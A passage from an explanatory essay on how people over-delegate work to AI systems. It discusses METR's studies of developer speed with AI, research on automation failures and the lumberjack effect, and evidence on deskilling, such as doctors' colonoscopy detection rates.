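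But if she always delegates jobs as long as the horizon, half of them still fail as the model improves, and by the end each failure wastes eight times as much work. The same improvement can therefore nearly eliminate failures for someone whose work stays the same, but leave the failure rate unchanged for someone who keeps giving the model longer jobs.

### Two studies of software developers

METR has also run two experiments on how AI affects experienced software developers. Both measured how long tasks took, not how many errors developers made, so they provide no direct evidence about lost accuracy. They are still relevant to over-delegation, which takes time into account.

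The first experiment ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers, who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, so an hour's work took about 71 minutes, with a confidence interval from 61 to 83 minutes.

The developers did not have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, so if the finished work was equally good, they must have chosen to use it where it slowed them down. They also did not notice the slowdown; Margondai and colleagues report that the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

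METR began the second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

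METR reports the later results as speedups of "−18%" and "−4%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. The interval around each estimate includes zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because it leaves out some developers and tasks. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

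Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one task like the one just described. Together, the ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If she submits only the nine, the experiment finds no saving.

Other problems added to the uncertainty. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

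METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates. That seems right, since most of the tasks missing from its data were ones where developers expected AI to save the most time. But METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, which falls well short of supporting a confident claim that developers went from 19% slower to 18% faster.

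Neither result shows whether developers now let more errors through. Some told METR that the quality of their code, the number of tests and the amount of documentation they wrote differed between the two conditions. Finishing a task faster could therefore reflect better tools or less careful work.

### More delegation and less checking

The developers who refused to work without AI are a sign that people delegate more as models improve, although the pay cut may explain some of the refusals. Survey results also suggest this. Margondai and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures showing that 21% of US workers in late 2025 said AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier.

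These figures don't show that people delegate more of the tasks that lie outside AI's frontier. The developers mostly held back tasks they expected AI to do well, and if they were right, giving those tasks to AI is sensible. The cost rises only when people can't tell which tasks AI does well, and the earlier experiments on human projection give some reason to expect that they can't. Vafa and colleagues, for example, showed how people can end up asking a stronger model exactly the questions it gets wrong.

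The evidence that people check less is weaker. Margondai and colleagues describe a survey of 319 knowledge workers about 936 uses of AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey compared different people and uses, so it doesn't show that anyone became less careful over time. Some of the confidence may also have been justified.

In the recruiter experiment, people with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. But Collins points out that the instructions also described the better system as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" and making "some". He suspects the wording mattered more than the percentages. If so, an employer might keep people careful by describing a good system less flatteringly.

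Even if people check as carefully as before, they may take longer to discover that some of their tasks are outside the frontier. Suppose a firm tries out an AI system on 20 typical tasks. If 20% of the firm's tasks are outside the frontier, the trial has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 64% if 5% are outside, and to 18% if 1% are.

The average loss on the remaining outside tasks may not fall either. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on three kinds of task, and the AI is right 10%, 40% and 70% of the time. If she accepts its answers unchecked, her accuracy falls by 70, 40 and 10 points, an average of 40. A new model is 15 points more accurate on all three. It is now better than she is at the third kind, which moves inside the frontier. The losses on the other two are 55 and 25 points, which still average 40 because the kind with the smallest loss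 is no longer included.

Fewer tasks are in that group, so the total harm still falls unless people delegate more of them. A study of failures alone can therefore overstate the total harm. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by researchers who have run experiments in safety-critical settings since 2020, warns that bad AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse. A finding like that concerns the harm when AI fails, but the total also depends on how often it fails.

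### What happens when other kinds of automation fail

Engineers have argued for decades about whether more automation makes failures worse. The idea that it does is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, citing their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them laboratory simulations of jobs such as flying aircraft or running industrial plants.

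The degree of automation (DOA) rises as a machine takes over later stages of a job. For example, a medical system might first flag abnormal symptoms, then combine them into a diagnosis, then recommend a treatment, and finally give it. DOA also rises as the machine needs less human involvement at any one stage.

Within each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 when the automation worked, so more automation generally went with better performance, but −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over. People also tended to be less aware of the situation as automation increased (−0.29).

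The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action, where the averages were 0.68 and −0.90. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. But the distinction is relevant to delegation, since a chatbot that summarises interviews supports analysis, while one that names the brand to invest in selects an action.

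Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning advise designers not to assume that the results of earlier experiments apply to complex work, because most participants in those experiments were students doing simpler tasks. The two had doubted in an earlier exchange that experimental data could predict how people perform with any reasonably complex system.

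Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study did not test the lumberjack effect properly. The automation helped crews follow procedures and never failed, although a valve in the plant did. Automation that keeps working during an emergency might well improve how people handle it. The study also did not measure performance in normal conditions. Its awareness test covered which readings were important, but crews needed to know their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference.

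The objection about the valve is convincing, and it greatly weakens the result on failures. But evidence about professionals is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex work.

The brand question partly fills that gap, because the BCG consultants were professionals and their automation did fail. But the experiment compared consultants with and without GPT-4, and didn't vary how much of the job GPT-4 did.

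The meta-analysis compared machines that did more of the job with machines that did less, whereas a better language model may do the same job with fewer mistakes. The results therefore apply more to the move from chatbots to agents than to models getting better at the same job.

The breakdowns were also visible. An operator knows she has to take over when her automation stops working, but a consultant with a well-written wrong recommendation gets no such signal. The meta-analysis could therefore understate the problem for plausible errors.

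### Which factors researchers have followed over time

Only the outside share has a reasonably good record from one generation of models to the next.

| Factor | Evidence over time | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks outside the frontier | Falling on many tests, with longer task horizons | How common such tasks are in an ordinary job |
| Share of those that people delegate | Overall use of AI is rising | Whether the delegated tasks were outside |
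| Average loss on each | Separate experiments with different tasks, people and models | The same task repeated with newer models |

An experiment could measure the other two by giving similar people AI systems of different quality and letting them choose what to delegate for several weeks. Each system would fail on the same few planted tasks, and a control group would do all the work without AI. If people with the better system delegated more of the planted tasks and caught fewer of the errors, that would directly show how people respond to improvement. The recruiter experiment had some of these features, but each recruiter worked through only one batch of applications, and the systems' errors were not matched.

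People's baseline performance without AI may also change. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures done without AI. Afterward, they found one in 22.4%. Critics object that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly. Classroom studies of calculators also found that pupils' mathematics improved, which is evidence against a general loss of skill.

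If people do lose skill, comparing their current accuracy with the AI's won't reveal it. Suppose a person gets a task right 85% of the time and an AI gets it right 70% of the time. The task is outside the frontier, and accepting the AI's answers lowers her accuracy by 15 points. After some years of delegating it, she might be right only 65% of the time on her own. The task would then be inside the frontier and the measured loss in accuracy would be zero, although the AI had not improved and the work was still 15 points less accurate than before. A firm can detect this only if it recorded how well its staff did before they began to delegate.
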